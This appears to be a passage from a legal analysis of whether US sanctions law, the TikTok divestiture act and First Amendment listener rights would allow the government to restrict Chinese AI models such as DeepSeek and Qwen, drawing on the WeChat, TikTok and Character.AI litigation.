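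In his *Mandel* dissent, Douglas suggested a sensible division that would have left national security to the Attorney General but given the office no power to choose which ideas Americans may hear. Under that approach, a court could defer to evidence that an app sends data to Chinese intelligence without deferring to a view that its answers are bad for Americans. The division is difficult to apply when the government says the answers themselves are the security threat.

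### The informational materials exemption

After *Keene*, liberal members of Congress said the decision would spur their efforts to rewrite laws restricting the flow of ideas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justices See No Threat of Censorship to Foreign Ideas*. In 1988 Congress passed the informational materials exemption, also called the Berman Amendment after Representative Howard Berman. The exemption took away much of the power the Treasury had used in *Teague*.

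That power came from the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. In 1977 Congress limited the act's economic powers to wartime but let existing embargoes continue. It gave presidents a separate statute for other emergencies, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The 1988 law added the exemption to both statutes and applied it to the older embargoes, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Suspension of provisions relating to ally of enemy*.

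The IEEPA version, in the U.S. Code section *Presidential authorities*, denies the president any authority to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of informational materials, whether commercial or not. The 1988 list named publications, films, posters, phonograph records, photographs, microfilms, microfiche, tapes and "other informational materials". The Treasury read the list narrowly. It refused the ABC television network a licence to broadcast the 1991 Pan American Games from Havana and won the lawsuit that followed, though it later settled.

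In 1994 Congress widened the exemption to "any information or informational materials". It added compact disks, CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds to the list of examples and made clear that the list was not exhaustive. It also added the words "regardless of format or medium of transmission", which make it hard to exclude something merely because it arrives electronically.

The exceptions in the 1994 text apply only to exports. The first covers items controlled under two sections of the Export Administration Act of 1979, though for one section only where the controls promote nonproliferation or antiterrorism policy. Congress repealed both sections in 2018, so it is unclear how much of this exception survives. The second covers material whose handling the espionage laws forbid. Neither exception affects a Chinese model coming into the US, but they could apply to data that US users send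 abroad. For example, an engineer who pastes secret defence data into DeepSeek's app is exporting it.

### The WeChat and TikTok rulings of 2020

In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against TikTok and WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social app. The Commerce Department then listed the prohibited transactions, which included offering the apps in US app stores. Three trial judges issued preliminary injunctions, which block a measure while a lawsuit continues.

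Only *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* rested on the Constitution. The plaintiffs were American users, many of whom relied on WeChat to communicate in Chinese with family and their local community. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco found serious questions about whether banning the app violated the First Amendment, even under intermediate scrutiny. The government had shown that China's activities raised significant security concerns, but it had little evidence that a ban for all users would address them. It also had narrower options, such as keeping the app off government devices.

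In *TikTok v. Trump*, Judge Carl Nichols in Washington relied on the statutory exemptions, so he did not need to decide the constitutional claim. The government argued that it was regulating business dealings between companies, not videos. Nichols replied that the statute also forbids indirect regulation, and that shutting down the service would stop users from exchanging films, photographs and news on it. In *Marland v. Trump*, brought by three people who made TikTok videos, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia also ruled against the government. She held that the videos were informational materials and that the government probably lacked the power to cut them off.

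President Biden revoked the orders in June 2021, before any appeals court had ruled on the merits. The decisions are therefore preliminary and do not bind other judges, but they are the closest guide to how a court would treat an emergency order against a Chinese chatbot.

### Weights, chatbots and outputs

There is a good argument that the exemption covers published weights, because they are a finished file and the statute covers "any information" regardless of format. The government would reply that everything on the statute's list is something people read, watch or listen to, whereas weights are a component that makes a machine work. But Congress thought it necessary to exclude certain export-controlled items, which suggests that it understood "information" to include technical information. The government evidently does not think that all imported software qualifies, since in 2024 the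 Commerce Department used powers derived from IEEPA to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. Weights are arguably more like information than antivirus software is, because researchers publish and study them, but no court has decided whether they qualify.

The location of the server may also matter. Someone who downloads Qwen from a server in China is plainly importing it, but someone who downloads it from an American server may not be. IEEPA applies only to property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. If the government relied on Alibaba's remaining copyright as that interest to ban domestic copies, a user could argue, following Nichols, that it was indirectly prohibiting the import of the model.

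A hosted chatbot is harder to fit within the exemption. The government would call DeepSeek's app a computing service, and the TikTok rulings only partly answer that argument, because TikTok carried videos that people had made, while DeepSeek's computers generate answers on request. Treasury rules for several sanctions programmes, including those on Cuba and Iran, also deny the exemption to materials "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, and a chatbot's answer doesn't exist when the user sends the prompt.

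The Treasury has applied such limits broadly. Until early 2004, it warned US academic publishers that peer review or editing of manuscripts from countries such as Cuba and Iran would break the law, according to the American Historical Association (2004). But the limit on unfinished work is hard to reconcile with the 1994 text, which lists news wire feeds, because subscribers to a wire service pay for stories that nobody has written yet. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so the Treasury would have to persuade a judge that its reading is the best one.

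A single output is the easiest of the three cases. If someone in China emails an American an essay that DeepSeek generated, the essay is information arriving from abroad, and the statute's protection does not depend on who or what wrote it. Protecting the essay would achieve little if the president could still ban the service, so users of the app would need a court to accept the reasoning about indirect regulation. If AWS generates the same essay in an American data centre, the essay crosses no border, so the user would have to argue that restricting the outputs indirectly restricts the import of the weights.

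IEEPA separately exempts personal communications that do not involve "a transfer of anything of value". This exemption is a weak basis for protecting chatbots, because a paying customer transfers money. Nichols rejected the idea that users' value to TikTok was enough to defeat the exemption, but the word "personal" still suggests that there must be a person at each end.

### Powers outside the exemption

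The exemption limits only the president's powers under IEEPA and the Trading with the Enemy Act. It therefore applies to the Commerce Department's programme for reviewing foreign information technology, which is based on IEEPA, but not to measures based on other laws. The government can still use the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the basis for the Entity List, to restrict what Americans send to a Chinese developer, although that act covers exports and is poorly suited to stopping downloads into the US. The government can also review foreign investments under the Defense Production Act, which Trump used in August 2020 to order TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to sell its US business. It can also decide what its own agencies buy.

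The exemption also does not limit Congress, which can amend it or pass a separate law against a particular app or model, as it did against TikTok in 2024. The reasoning in *TikTok v. Trump* and *Marland* would not help users challenge such a law, and they would have to rely on the First Amendment, as the WeChat users did.

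## What the TikTok decision settled and left open

In 2020 judges said the president could not use emergency powers to shut TikTok out of the American market without Congress. In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act (PAFACA), which required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to sell the app's US operation or lose that market. The Supreme Court upheld the act in January 2025. The case is the closest the Court has come to the question of a foreign chatbot, but the justices relied on facts about TikTok that only some AI models share.

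### What the law forbids

PAFACA forbids companies to support certain foreign apps in the US, but does not directly forbid a foreign company to run such an app or an American to use it. Under the text, which Counsel Stack's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals* reproduces, nobody may distribute, maintain or update a "foreign adversary controlled application" through an app store, or provide internet hosting that enables someone else to do so. The act therefore binds companies such as Apple, Google and Oracle. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for each American who used or updated the app as a result of the violation, which would come to $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million users. The Attorney General may not enforce the act against individual users.

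The foreign adversaries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company is under an adversary's control if it is based in one of those countries, if people or companies based there own at least 20% of it, or if it is subject to their direction. Congress named ByteDance and TikTok in the act, so the ban on supporting their apps took effect automatically on 19 January 2025, 270 days after President Biden signed the act. For another company's app, the President must first give public notice, report to Congress on the threat and determine that the app significantly endangers national security. The ban takes effect 270 days after that determination.

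An owner can avoid or end the ban through a "qualified divestiture". The President must find that the sale ends the adversary's control and rules out any operational relationship with the former owner, including cooperation on the content recommendation algorithm. If the parties have signed binding agreements, the President may delay the ban once, for up to 90 days.

The President could use this power against DeepSeek's app only if the company that runs it is a "covered company". Such a company must run a website or app with more than a million monthly users, who can create accounts to generate, share and view content. The website or app must also let users produce or distribute content that other users can view. DeepSeek's app has accounts and probably enough users, but it answers each person privately. Alston Privacy's *DeepSeek grabs headlines but could it be unlawful by April*, a law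 firm's analysis written soon after the app's launch, says the definition reads like one for a social network and finds no sign that DeepSeek meets it.

The government would have a better argument that a chatbot app meets the definition if the app let users publish their conversations through links or in a public gallery, because other users could then view them. A court might still doubt that Congress meant to cover a chatbot just because it has a minor sharing feature, and the developer could remove the feature to fall outside the definition.

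This gap does not help ByteDance's own chatbot, Doubao, because the part of the act that names ByteDance applies to any website or app the company operates, whether or not users can see each other's content. But PAFACA fits open weights poorly, whoever published them, because it applies to an application that the foreign company operates "directly or indirectly", and someone who runs Qwen at home operates it without Alibaba's involvement. Congress would therefore need a new law to restrict most Chinese AI, and the government would defend that law by citing the TikTok rulings.

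### The appeals court's ruling

Congress sent all challenges to PAFACA to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* in December 2024. Judge Douglas Ginsburg first rejected the government's argument that the First Amendment did not apply. The government relied on *Arcara*, which involved a general health law applied to a bookshop, but PAFACA singled out a company that selects videos for its users. The Supreme Court had recognized that kind of selection as speech a few months earlier, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Foreign ownership did not defeat the claim either, because TikTok Inc., which provides the app in the US, is a California company.

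Ginsburg then assumed, without deciding, that strict scrutiny applied, and held that the act survived it. Lyons (2024), in *What’s Next After Court Upholds TikTok Ban*, found the result unsurprising after the oral argument, although few statutes survive strict scrutiny.

The government gave two reasons for the act. The first was to stop China from collecting Americans' data. Chinese hackers had already taken personnel files from the US government and financial data on 147 million Americans from a credit-reporting agency, and Chinese law requires companies to give the state access to the data they hold. The second was to stop China from covertly manipulating what Americans see on TikTok. The evidence for this was thinner. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the US, though it said that ByteDance and TikTok had censored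 content elsewhere in response to Chinese demands. Ginsburg thought it striking that TikTok never squarely denied manipulating content at China's direction, and he accepted the government's prediction that the company would try to comply if China asked.

TikTok's main alternative to a sale was a security agreement it had spent two years negotiating. Oracle would have inspected the source code, and the government could have shut the app down in certain circumstances. Officials rejected it because some data would still have gone to China and they could not check whether ByteDance was keeping its promises. Ginsburg deferred to their judgment. He also thought that neither warning labels nor government speech could remedy manipulation that nobody could detect.

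The users relied on *Lamont*. Ginsburg replied that Congress was not trying to control the flow of ideas, because a new owner could show the same videos and Americans could still read as much Chinese propaganda as they liked. He then used *Lamont* against TikTok, arguing that the security agreement would have given the government a continuing role in running a communications platform, which he likened to that of the postal officials "astride the flow" of mail in 1965. This second argument treats *Lamont* as a case about government control over what reaches the public, as the broad reading does. The first depends on Americans keeping access to the content, so Ginsburg could not have made it about a law that banned the videos themselves.

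Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan agreed with the result but would have applied only intermediate scrutiny. He read *Lamont* narrowly and also distinguished it, reasoning that officials in that case had picked out mail by its viewpoint and that people can argue with open propaganda but not with manipulation they don't know about.

Srinivasan also relied on a century of limits on foreign ownership, and saw the TikTok sale as part of that tradition. In 1912 Congress restricted radio licences to US citizens and companies. In 1927 it excluded any company with a foreign director or a fifth of its stock in foreign hands. In 1934, after the Navy warned about espionage and "subversive propaganda", it let regulators refuse licences to subsidiaries of foreign-dominated companies. Regulators have since applied similar reasoning to telephone and data lines, and in 2021 they revoked China Telecom's authorisation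 to operate lines in the US.

This history is good evidence that Congress may limit who controls a communications channel in the US. It is weaker evidence about limits on what Americans may receive, because none of those laws stopped anyone from listening to Radio Moscow on shortwave. DeepSeek's app is at least comparable to a foreign-controlled channel, since the company continues to control what the app answers. The comparison doesn't extend to a downloaded model, because its developer no longer controls it.

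### The Supreme Court's narrower route

The Supreme Court heard *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 10 January 2025 and ruled a week later, two days before the ban took effect. In an unsigned opinion with no dissents, it upheld the act solely because of concerns about data collection.

The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It doubted that PAFACA directly regulated expression, since the act dealt with corporate control and did not regulate the users who had sued. A law aimed at something other than speech can still come under the First Amendment if it falls disproportionately on people engaged in speech, and the Court accepted that an effective ban would burden TikTok's users "in a non-trivial way". But it thought the case might fall outside that rule because of the act's focus on a foreign adversary and the number of causal steps between a sale order and any loss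 of speech. The question it left open matters because, as the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* explains, a law that burdens expression only incidentally usually faces less demanding review.

The Court then chose intermediate scrutiny. The act was content-neutral on its face, since TikTok could not escape it by showing different videos. The aim of keeping data from China was also neutral, because it had nothing to do with the videos' content. TikTok objected that Congress had singled it out by name, which often suggests hostility to a speaker's message. The Court replied that TikTok's scale, its sensitive data and its exposure to Chinese control justified treating it differently.

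The Court cited reports that TikTok collected users' ages, phone numbers, precise locations and private messages. If a user shared a contact list, the company could obtain names, photos and job titles of people who had never used the app. The government feared that China would use such information to track federal employees, blackmail people and spy on companies. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had more efficient ways to get what it wanted. The Court held that Congress may act on a reasonable prediction, even if China had not yet used TikTok in this way.

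Intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive measure, so the Court spent little time on TikTok's proposed alternatives, which included disclosure rules, limits on data sharing and the security agreement. It stressed that Congress had imposed only "a conditional ban", which a sale would lift.

TikTok's last argument was that the government's worry about covert manipulation concerned content, so the whole act should face strict scrutiny. The Court did not decide whether the worry was content-based or which test applies to a law with both kinds of justification. It found that Congress would have passed the act even if protecting data had been its only reason. The Supreme Court therefore did not endorse the D.C. Circuit's view that preventing covert manipulation is a compelling interest.

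The justices also warned against reading their decision too broadly, citing the new technology and the rushed timetable. They wrote that a law against "any other speaker" would need "a distinct inquiry". A lower court hearing a challenge about DeepSeek could use the same method, but would have to examine the facts about DeepSeek separately.

Two justices wrote separately. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have held outright that the First Amendment applied, because selecting videos is expression and creators have a right to associate with the publisher they prefer. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed only with the result. He had serious doubts that the act was content-neutral, but thought keeping Americans' data from an adversary was a compelling interest under any test. He was pleased that the Court ignored the classified evidence, which TikTok's lawyers could not see.

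Gorsuch also praised the Court for not endorsing the manipulation argument. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote, noting that journalists and publishers constantly make choices they don't explain. He distinguished speaking with a foreign adversary, or in its favour, from letting it spy on Americans. This reasoning would favour the user if the government's only complaint about a Chinese model were the slant of its answers. However, no other justice joined Gorsuch's opinion.

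### What the Court said about recipients

The burdens the challengers listed included the loss of their "receipt of information and ideas". The Court replied that it had recognized a number of these interests in earlier cases, and it cited *Martin v. City of Struthers*, the leafleting case, for the right to receive information. It did not discuss recipients further or cite *Lamont*.

The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, so it did not need to separate users' interest in watching videos from their interest in posting them or from TikTok Inc.'s interest in selecting them. It upheld the act as applied to everyone who had sued. The decision means that a right to receive will not defeat a content-neutral law with a sound data-protection purpose, but it leaves open how much protection the right provides when no American speaker has a claim alongside it, as is the case for users of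 DeepSeek's app. The Court repeated in a footnote that ByteDance's expression abroad has no First Amendment protection, but it did not suggest that Americans therefore have no interest in receiving it.

### Criticism and defence

Critics object most to how little proof the government needed. *DC Circuit Says the TikTok Ban Is Censorship, But Upholds It Anyway*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog about the appeals court's decision, warned against "knowingly sacrificing our free speech today" to guard against a speculative future risk. This complaint applies less to the Supreme Court's ruling, because it rests only on the concern about data collection, and nobody disputed that TikTok collected a great deal of data. But the Court still relied on a forecast of what China might do, and it accepted that other companies gather similar data.

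The finding about Congress's motives is harder to defend. According to the Court, the House committee's report, *House Report 118-417*, focused "overwhelmingly" on data, but it also warned that adversaries could use such apps to "push misinformation, disinformation, and propaganda" on Americans. The ban on cooperating over the recommendation algorithm also looks more like a rule about content than one about privacy. The government explained that ByteDance trained the algorithm on Americans' data, and the Court accepted that explanation. The Court may have been right that Congress would have acted on concerns about data alone, but its approach makes it easy for Congress to pursue a content-based aim under intermediate scrutiny if it also has a good neutral reason and a record to support it.

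Defenders can reply that the act did not restrict content. If ByteDance had sold TikTok promptly, Americans could have kept watching the same videos, including any that praised the Chinese government. The act also had unusually broad support in Congress, with votes of 352 to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate, and it came only after officials had spent years on alternatives. Gorsuch gave the fullest account of why those alternatives fell short. He reasoned that warning users would not protect the people in their contact lists, that Chinese agents would not fear American penalties, and that enforcing a ban on data exports might require the government to monitor Americans' data itself.

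The defence of the data ruling is persuasive for an app that its foreign owner still runs, because no court can retrieve a person's messages and contacts once China has copied them. That defence does not work for a law that addresses no data problem, and the Court did not claim that it would.

### Enforcement and the sale

TikTok went offline for American users on the evening of 18 January 2025 and returned the next day. President Trump took office on 20 January and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the act for 75 days. An encyclopedia entry, *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, lists three further extensions by September 2025, although the act provides for only one. TIME described the result as a "Kafkaesque legal limbo", in which the app stayed available because the President refused to enforce the law.

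TikTok signed a deal that December for an American joint venture. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX would together own 45%, and affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors would hold nearly a third, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The deal closed on 22 January 2026, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance kept 19.9%, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026). That is just below the 20% at which the act treats a company as foreign-controlled. The venture's tasks include retraining the recommendation algorithm and keeping US users' data in Oracle's cloud, according to BGR's *TikTok In America Is Now US-Owned With Major Changes Coming*.

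A change in who controls TikTok's servers and algorithm can reduce a security risk without changing anything on the user's phone. Masnick, Bode and Gellis therefore go too far when they argue in *bytedance*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, that the security scare was baseless because users never had to switch to a new app. But the government did say the danger justified closing the app, and then left it under Chinese control for another year. Future challengers can cite that as a precedent when officials next tell a court that a foreign app is too dangerous to leave in place.

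### TikTok's facts and AI models

The TikTok ruling rested on the app's scale, the data it collected, Chinese control and the option to sell. The data argument is at least as strong for a hosted chatbot such as DeepSeek's app. The company's privacy policy covers prompts, device identifiers and "keystroke patterns or rhythms", as Alston Privacy notes, and all of this data goes to China, whereas TikTok had moved its US platform to Oracle's cloud. *If Biden Knocked Tiktok, Can Trump Deep-Six DeepSeek?* (2025), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that the government's interest is greater for DeepSeek because people ask chatbots about everything, including confidential work. It also argues that users have a weaker free-speech claim to a machine's answers than to videos people have made, a point that neither TikTok court had to consider.

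Running a model's weights on a home computer need not give China any data to collect, however many people do it. TikTok's 170 million users mattered because the company could combine their information into one enormous dataset, and a million people running Qwen separately don't create such a dataset for Alibaba. The number of users does matter for DeepSeek's chatbot app, but the government would have to prove how many Americans use it. The Court set no minimum, and even if DeepSeek has far fewer American users than TikTok, they could include many people with sensitive jobs.

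The app is also under foreign control, but a downloaded copy of Qwen is not. The government could reply that Alibaba shaped the model's answers during training and that the user may not notice a bias. That is a covert-manipulation argument, so the government would be relying on the interest that the Supreme Court declined to rule on.

A sale is a less certain alternative to a ban for DeepSeek's app than it was for TikTok. TikTok had an American company, a brand and millions of creators' accounts to sell, while a Chinese developer that serves Americans from abroad may have little in the US to sell. Congress could still let DeepSeek license its model to an American operator, and AWS already offers DeepSeek models from the US. A court might therefore decide that most users could avoid the burden of a ban on the app by changing provider.

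A sale would not help someone who runs Qwen at home. Alibaba could sell its copyright or its whole AI business, but the file on the user's disk and its origin would stay the same. A federal law against running that file would bind the user directly, which PAFACA never did, and it would be an outright ban with no condition that anyone could meet.

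## Whether AI outputs are something a listener has a right to receive

The people who challenged the WeChat and TikTok bans wanted messages and videos that other people had made, but an American who asks a Qwen model about Taiwan's history gets text that no person wrote. If the First Amendment does not cover such text, a challenge to a ban on the model fails before the government has to defend its reasons. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question, and the few lower-court decisions that address similar issues are tentative.

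### The listener argument

The most promising case for protection starts with the reader. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, accept that an AI program has no self to express and no rights of its own. They also find it hard to say whether a company's speech rights extend to text that its staff could not have predicted. But they think the answer may not matter, because the users have rights too. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, makes the same argument with fewer doubts. It has three premises and a conclusion:

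1. People have a First Amendment right of their own to receive information.
2. That right does not depend on whether the speaker has rights.
3. AI outputs convey information to the people who read them.
4. The government therefore has to justify interfering with those outputs.

Volokh and colleagues support the first two premises with the examples of advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda, which the Supreme Court has protected largely for the audience's sake. They add that Americans clearly have a protected interest in reading Machiavelli, even though courts sometimes hold that the dead have no constitutional rights. Barthold lists eight Supreme Court decisions, from *Martin v. City of Struthers* in 1943 to *Packingham v. North Carolina* in 2017, which struck down a law keeping registered sex offenders off social media.

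The list is less conclusive than Barthold suggests. It leaves out *Kleindienst v. Mandel*, which the listeners lost, and includes *Pico*, which produced no binding ruling on the right to receive. In all eight cases, the listener wanted to receive something a person had written or said. The cases support the first two premises much better than the third.

The government might answer that it is regulating only companies, and that users remain free to read whatever the companies still offer. Barthold responds with *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had convicted a bookseller under an ordinance that did not require proof that he knew an obscene book's contents. The Court reversed the conviction because booksellers would then stock only books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books they had not. By the same reasoning, a law that made AWS drop Qwen would also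 restrict AWS's customers.

A court could accept this conclusion and still uphold a ban, as the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law after assuming that the First Amendment applied. Brown (2026) points out in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* that a right to information can also support regulation. If the right exists to keep citizens well informed, it might justify requiring chatbots to present contrasting views. This is a philosophical argument about what governments owe their citizens, and it has little support in US constitutional law under *Houchins v. KQED*.

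### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The argument had its first serious test in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell, had spent a long time on Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters, talking to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, for negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and selling a defective product.

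Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a win for Garcia would violate the public's right to receive protected speech. It cited earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on *Dungeons and Dragons*, according to Courthouse News.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando refused to dismiss most of the claims. She held that the company could raise its users' rights, comparing it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But she called the users' right to receive the chatbots' output "purported", and held only that the company was entitled to argue for it. A news report carried by Middle Tennessee State University overstates the ruling when it says she found that users had a right to receive the chatbots' "speech".

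Conway then wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared its chatbots to video-game characters and social media, both of which have First Amendment protection, but she thought it had not explained how they were alike. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas through devices such as plot and dialogue. Conway asked whether the chatbot's output was expressive in the same way, and drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question in *Moody v. NetChoice* about whether any human has made an expressive choice when a platform leaves decisions about content to an AI tool.

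Conway left open whether the company's models are speech, so the company could have tried again with evidence about how it built and trained them. Courthouse News incorrectly reported that she had ruled the models "are not speech".

A commentary from the AEI think tank identifies a real weakness in Conway's reasoning. She allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive, but tested that right by asking about editorial choices, which matter mainly to a speaker's claim. Her approach is defensible only if a listener's right is limited to speech and speech requires someone to have meant something by it, and both assumptions are disputed.

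Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from FIRE, a free-speech group that supported the request. The case later settled without a final ruling on whether the outputs were speech. The company, which faced several suits over the deaths of minors, went bankrupt in October 2026 (Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). It plans to sell some assets to Disney for $20 million (Talk 650 KSTE, *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million*, 2026).

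Later cases have added little. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a Minnesota law against "nudify" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. A judge ruled against xAI in September because it had waited almost three months to sue, according to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026). Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a case that may test the question more directly. The widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband, and she disputes OpenAI's First Amendment defence.

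### Words that nobody meant

Garcia argued that an output is not speech unless it reflects a human intention to communicate. She relied partly on a 1983 case about a talking cat, recounted in the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The cat's owners, who exhibited him for money, had challenged a business licence requirement in Augusta, Georgia. The appeals court doubted that the cat had free-speech rights.

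Conway cited the case in a footnote for the point that a chatbot is not a person. That point is correct, but it does not weaken the listener argument, which does not claim that the chatbot has rights.

Volokh and colleagues discuss a better version of the objection, from the law professor Dan Burk. Burk compares AI text to patterns in clouds or the sound in a seashell, where people may find meaning that nobody put there. Volokh and colleagues reply that developers design models to produce text that people understand, and then train them to favour some kinds of content over others. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) adds that users shape the output through their prompts. EFF, a digital-rights group, took a similar position in a joint brief with the Center for Democracy and Technology.

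This is a good answer to the seashell comparison because, unlike the sea, an AI model is trained by people. It is less persuasive about any particular sentence the model produces. Alibaba's engineers may have intended Qwen to answer questions about history accurately, or in a way Chinese regulators would accept, without anyone intending the specific words an American user reads. A court that requires a specific intended message will probably not find one.

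There is little reason to make a listener's right to receive AI outputs depend on whether the AI is making an assertion. Brown describes an argument by the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn that a language model cannot assert anything, because nobody can hold it to account. If it proves unreliable, people just trust it less, as they would a faulty thermometer. Even if that is right, people learn the temperature from working thermometers, and a student can learn about the Chinese civil war from an accurate AI account.

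### Whether there has to be a speaker

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that having an audience cannot turn a sound into speech, just as a tree that falls in a forest has not spoken even if someone hears it. The legal scholars Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik similarly argue that the listener's right covers only communications that humans generate. Volokh and colleagues counter that Americans may read the words of foreign governments and dead authors, even though neither have speech rights of their own.

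Those examples don't fully answer the objection. Machiavelli has no constitutional rights, but he did write *The Prince*. His example supports the second premise, that a listener's right can exist without a speaker who has rights, but not the further claim that it can exist without any speaker.

The government could cite *Zemel v. Rusk*, which treated travel to Cuba as action rather than speech. It could argue that someone who runs Qwen on a home computer, like a traveller, obtains information that nobody is sending. Using the model would then be a way of investigating the world, which the government may restrict as it restricts travel.

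A better reply starts from what the government is trying to suppress. Volokh and colleagues imagine a state law against AI output that criticises the government or discusses abortion. Such a law would keep arguments from voters because of their content, which is the danger the First Amendment exists to prevent, whether a columnist or a computer composed them. The sound of falling trees doesn't raise this concern because governments have no reason to ban it for its power to persuade.

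The reply is strong against any law that targets what a model tells people, but weaker if Congress bans a model for a reason unrelated to its answers, such as a hidden flaw that lets intruders into the user's computer. A court might then ask whether running the software is protected activity at all, and the objection about the missing speaker would matter more.

Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, reluctantly concludes that current doctrine protects AI-generated content despite the harm it can do. Mei fears that the First Amendment is turning into a general veto on regulation. Bangert (2025), in *AI's Challenges to Free Speech Doctrine*, is less sure that the doctrine protects this content, and reads recent Supreme Court cases as leaving room to deny protection where an AI system's decisions are too remote from any human's.

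### Words as the behaviour of a product

Critics also describe an output as something a product does, like a car's braking. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, filed a brief in *Garcia* arguing that the chatbot's outputs should not count as protected speech. If the government may order a car with bad brakes recalled, perhaps it may also order a chatbot that gives dangerous answers withdrawn. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that the output is speech, not conduct, and warns that treating it as conduct would let officials decide what a model may tell people.

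Conway's treatment of the product claims suggests that a court need not choose between these descriptions. She allowed the claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas in the conversations. She discussed a case in which Lyft's app had allegedly distracted a driver. A court could find that app defective without objecting to the words on its screen. The same division would let the government regulate how DeepSeek's app stores data without deciding whether its answers are speech, but it is harder to apply when the alleged defect is the answer itself.

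In summer 2026, a federal judge in California refused to block a state law restricting personalised feeds for children, calling such feeds a "mirror" of users' own interests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what users will find interesting are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. The government could also call a chatbot's answer a mirror, because it responds to the user's prompt. But the ruling concerned how platforms choose which posts to show, whereas a chatbot's answer is itself what the user reads. An answer about Taiwan, for example, contains claims that the user did not supply.

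The other ruling requires Google to defend a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements that its AI made, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A defamation claim makes sense only if readers take the output as a statement of fact about a real person. Courts that allow such claims will find it awkward to hold that outputs convey nothing, so the ruling indirectly gives the third premise some support. The ruling doesn't show that the First Amendment protects the outputs, because governments may punish defamation.

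### Why a foreign model is the hardest case

If users of an American model lose the listener argument, they may still benefit from the developer's rights. Barthold's second argument is that AI companies exercise editorial control when they select training data and set guardrails, and OpenAI could make that argument for itself. DeepSeek cannot, because under the 2020 ruling on AIDS funding, foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The model has no rights either, so people who use DeepSeek's app depend entirely on the second premise.

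*Lamont* comes closest to a precedent. The Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive the *Peking Review* even though the speaker was a foreign state, but the magazine had human editors. Scholars would protect listeners when a text has no human author, but no Supreme Court decision involves both a foreign state speaker and a text without a human author. A court could treat the two issues separately. It could find that Alibaba's choices in training Qwen make its outputs meaningful enough to count as speech, as the editors' choices did for the magazine, and that the right to receive those outputs belongs to the American reader.

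Mark and Scher also write, citing the law professor Peter Salib, that the "marketplace of ideas" includes only speakers within US jurisdiction. This fits the AIDS-funding case if it means only that speakers outside US jurisdiction can't sue over their own speech, but if it also limits what Americans may read, it is hard to reconcile with *Lamont*, where the publisher was in Beijing.

The law professor Lawrence Lessig points to another precedent that favors the government, *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), which upheld a ban on election spending by certain foreigners even though American voters might have wanted to hear what they had to say. Volokh and colleagues answer that *Bluman* belongs to a special set of rules about foreigners' part in American self-government, including elections, and theirs is the better reading. However, a government worried about Chinese models advising voters could try to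 extend *Bluman* to election-related outputs.

The user may also have a claim as a speaker. Several federal appeals courts have recognized a right to film police officers in public, because recording helps the person filming to speak. Volokh and colleagues similarly treat AI programs as tools for producing the user's speech. This argument applies equally to foreign models, because film shot on a Chinese-made camera is still the speech of the person who shot it. If an American drafts a letter to a senator with Qwen, edits it and sends it, the letter is that person's speech.

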